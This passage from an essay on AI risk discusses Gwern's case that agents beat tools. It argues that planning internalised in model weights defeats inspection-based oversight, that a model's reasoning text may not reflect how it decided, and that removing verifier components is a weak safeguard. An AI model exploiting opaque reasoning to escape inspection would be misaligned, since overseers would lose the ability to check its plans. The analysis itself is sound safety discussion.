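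Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that learns to choose actions can learn which data to study, how long to compute and when to use outside software. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when not to act.

Models that learn when to call a code interpreter fit this argument. They also make a hybrid system harder to distinguish from a single model, because the model's output determines whether an outside program runs for each problem. Gwern writes that there is "no hard Cartesian boundary between an algorithm & its environment".

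The argument gives a reason to expect pressure towards agents, but doesn't show how strong that pressure will be. K. Eric Drexler, whose work Gwern lists as a contrary view, argued in 2019 that narrow tools would still win out economically. So far, companies have put great effort into building agents, as Gwern expected, but they also sell tools.

Internalisation undermines the part of Karnofsky's proposal that relies on inspecting how a planner chose its plan. When a planner is a separate program, people can inspect the options it considered and the scores it gave them. When the planning happens in a network's weights, they see only the answer and perhaps some reasoning text that may not reflect how the model reached it. The other part of the proposal is unaffected, because people can still refuse to let the model carry out its plans.

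Refusing a model permission to act on its plans would not make them harmless, because someone else could use them. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that language models that can plan but don't act could speed up later agents. A single model whose plans were used this way would be the outside planner in another system.

### Free checkers and tasks without them

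A simpler objection to the whole discussion is that if anyone can attach a verifier in minutes, it hardly matters for risk whether the verifier's work is done in the weights or in a separate program. Python interpreters and proof checkers are free, and agents already use them. The tools are also getting easier to use. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), Cook, who leads automated reasoning at Amazon Web Services, says that language models can make proof tools such as Lean and Isabelle "vastly easier to use".

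This objection is largely right for software and mathematics. It also means that removing a component is a weak safeguard in those fields, because a user who has the model can put the component back.

The objection fails where no checker exists. For example, no program can certify that a negotiating strategy will work or that a political campaign will change people's minds. In these cases, an agent has to rely on what it learned elsewhere, on a learned judge, or on the results of its actions.

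Real outcomes can train a model without anyone writing a verifier. Gwern's example is YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a person would watch to reinforcement learning, with users' behaviour as the feedback. That works because millions of people respond within minutes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used more than five million scored answers. Business plans that take a year to succeed or fail can't provide feedback nearly that fast, and each failure does real damage.
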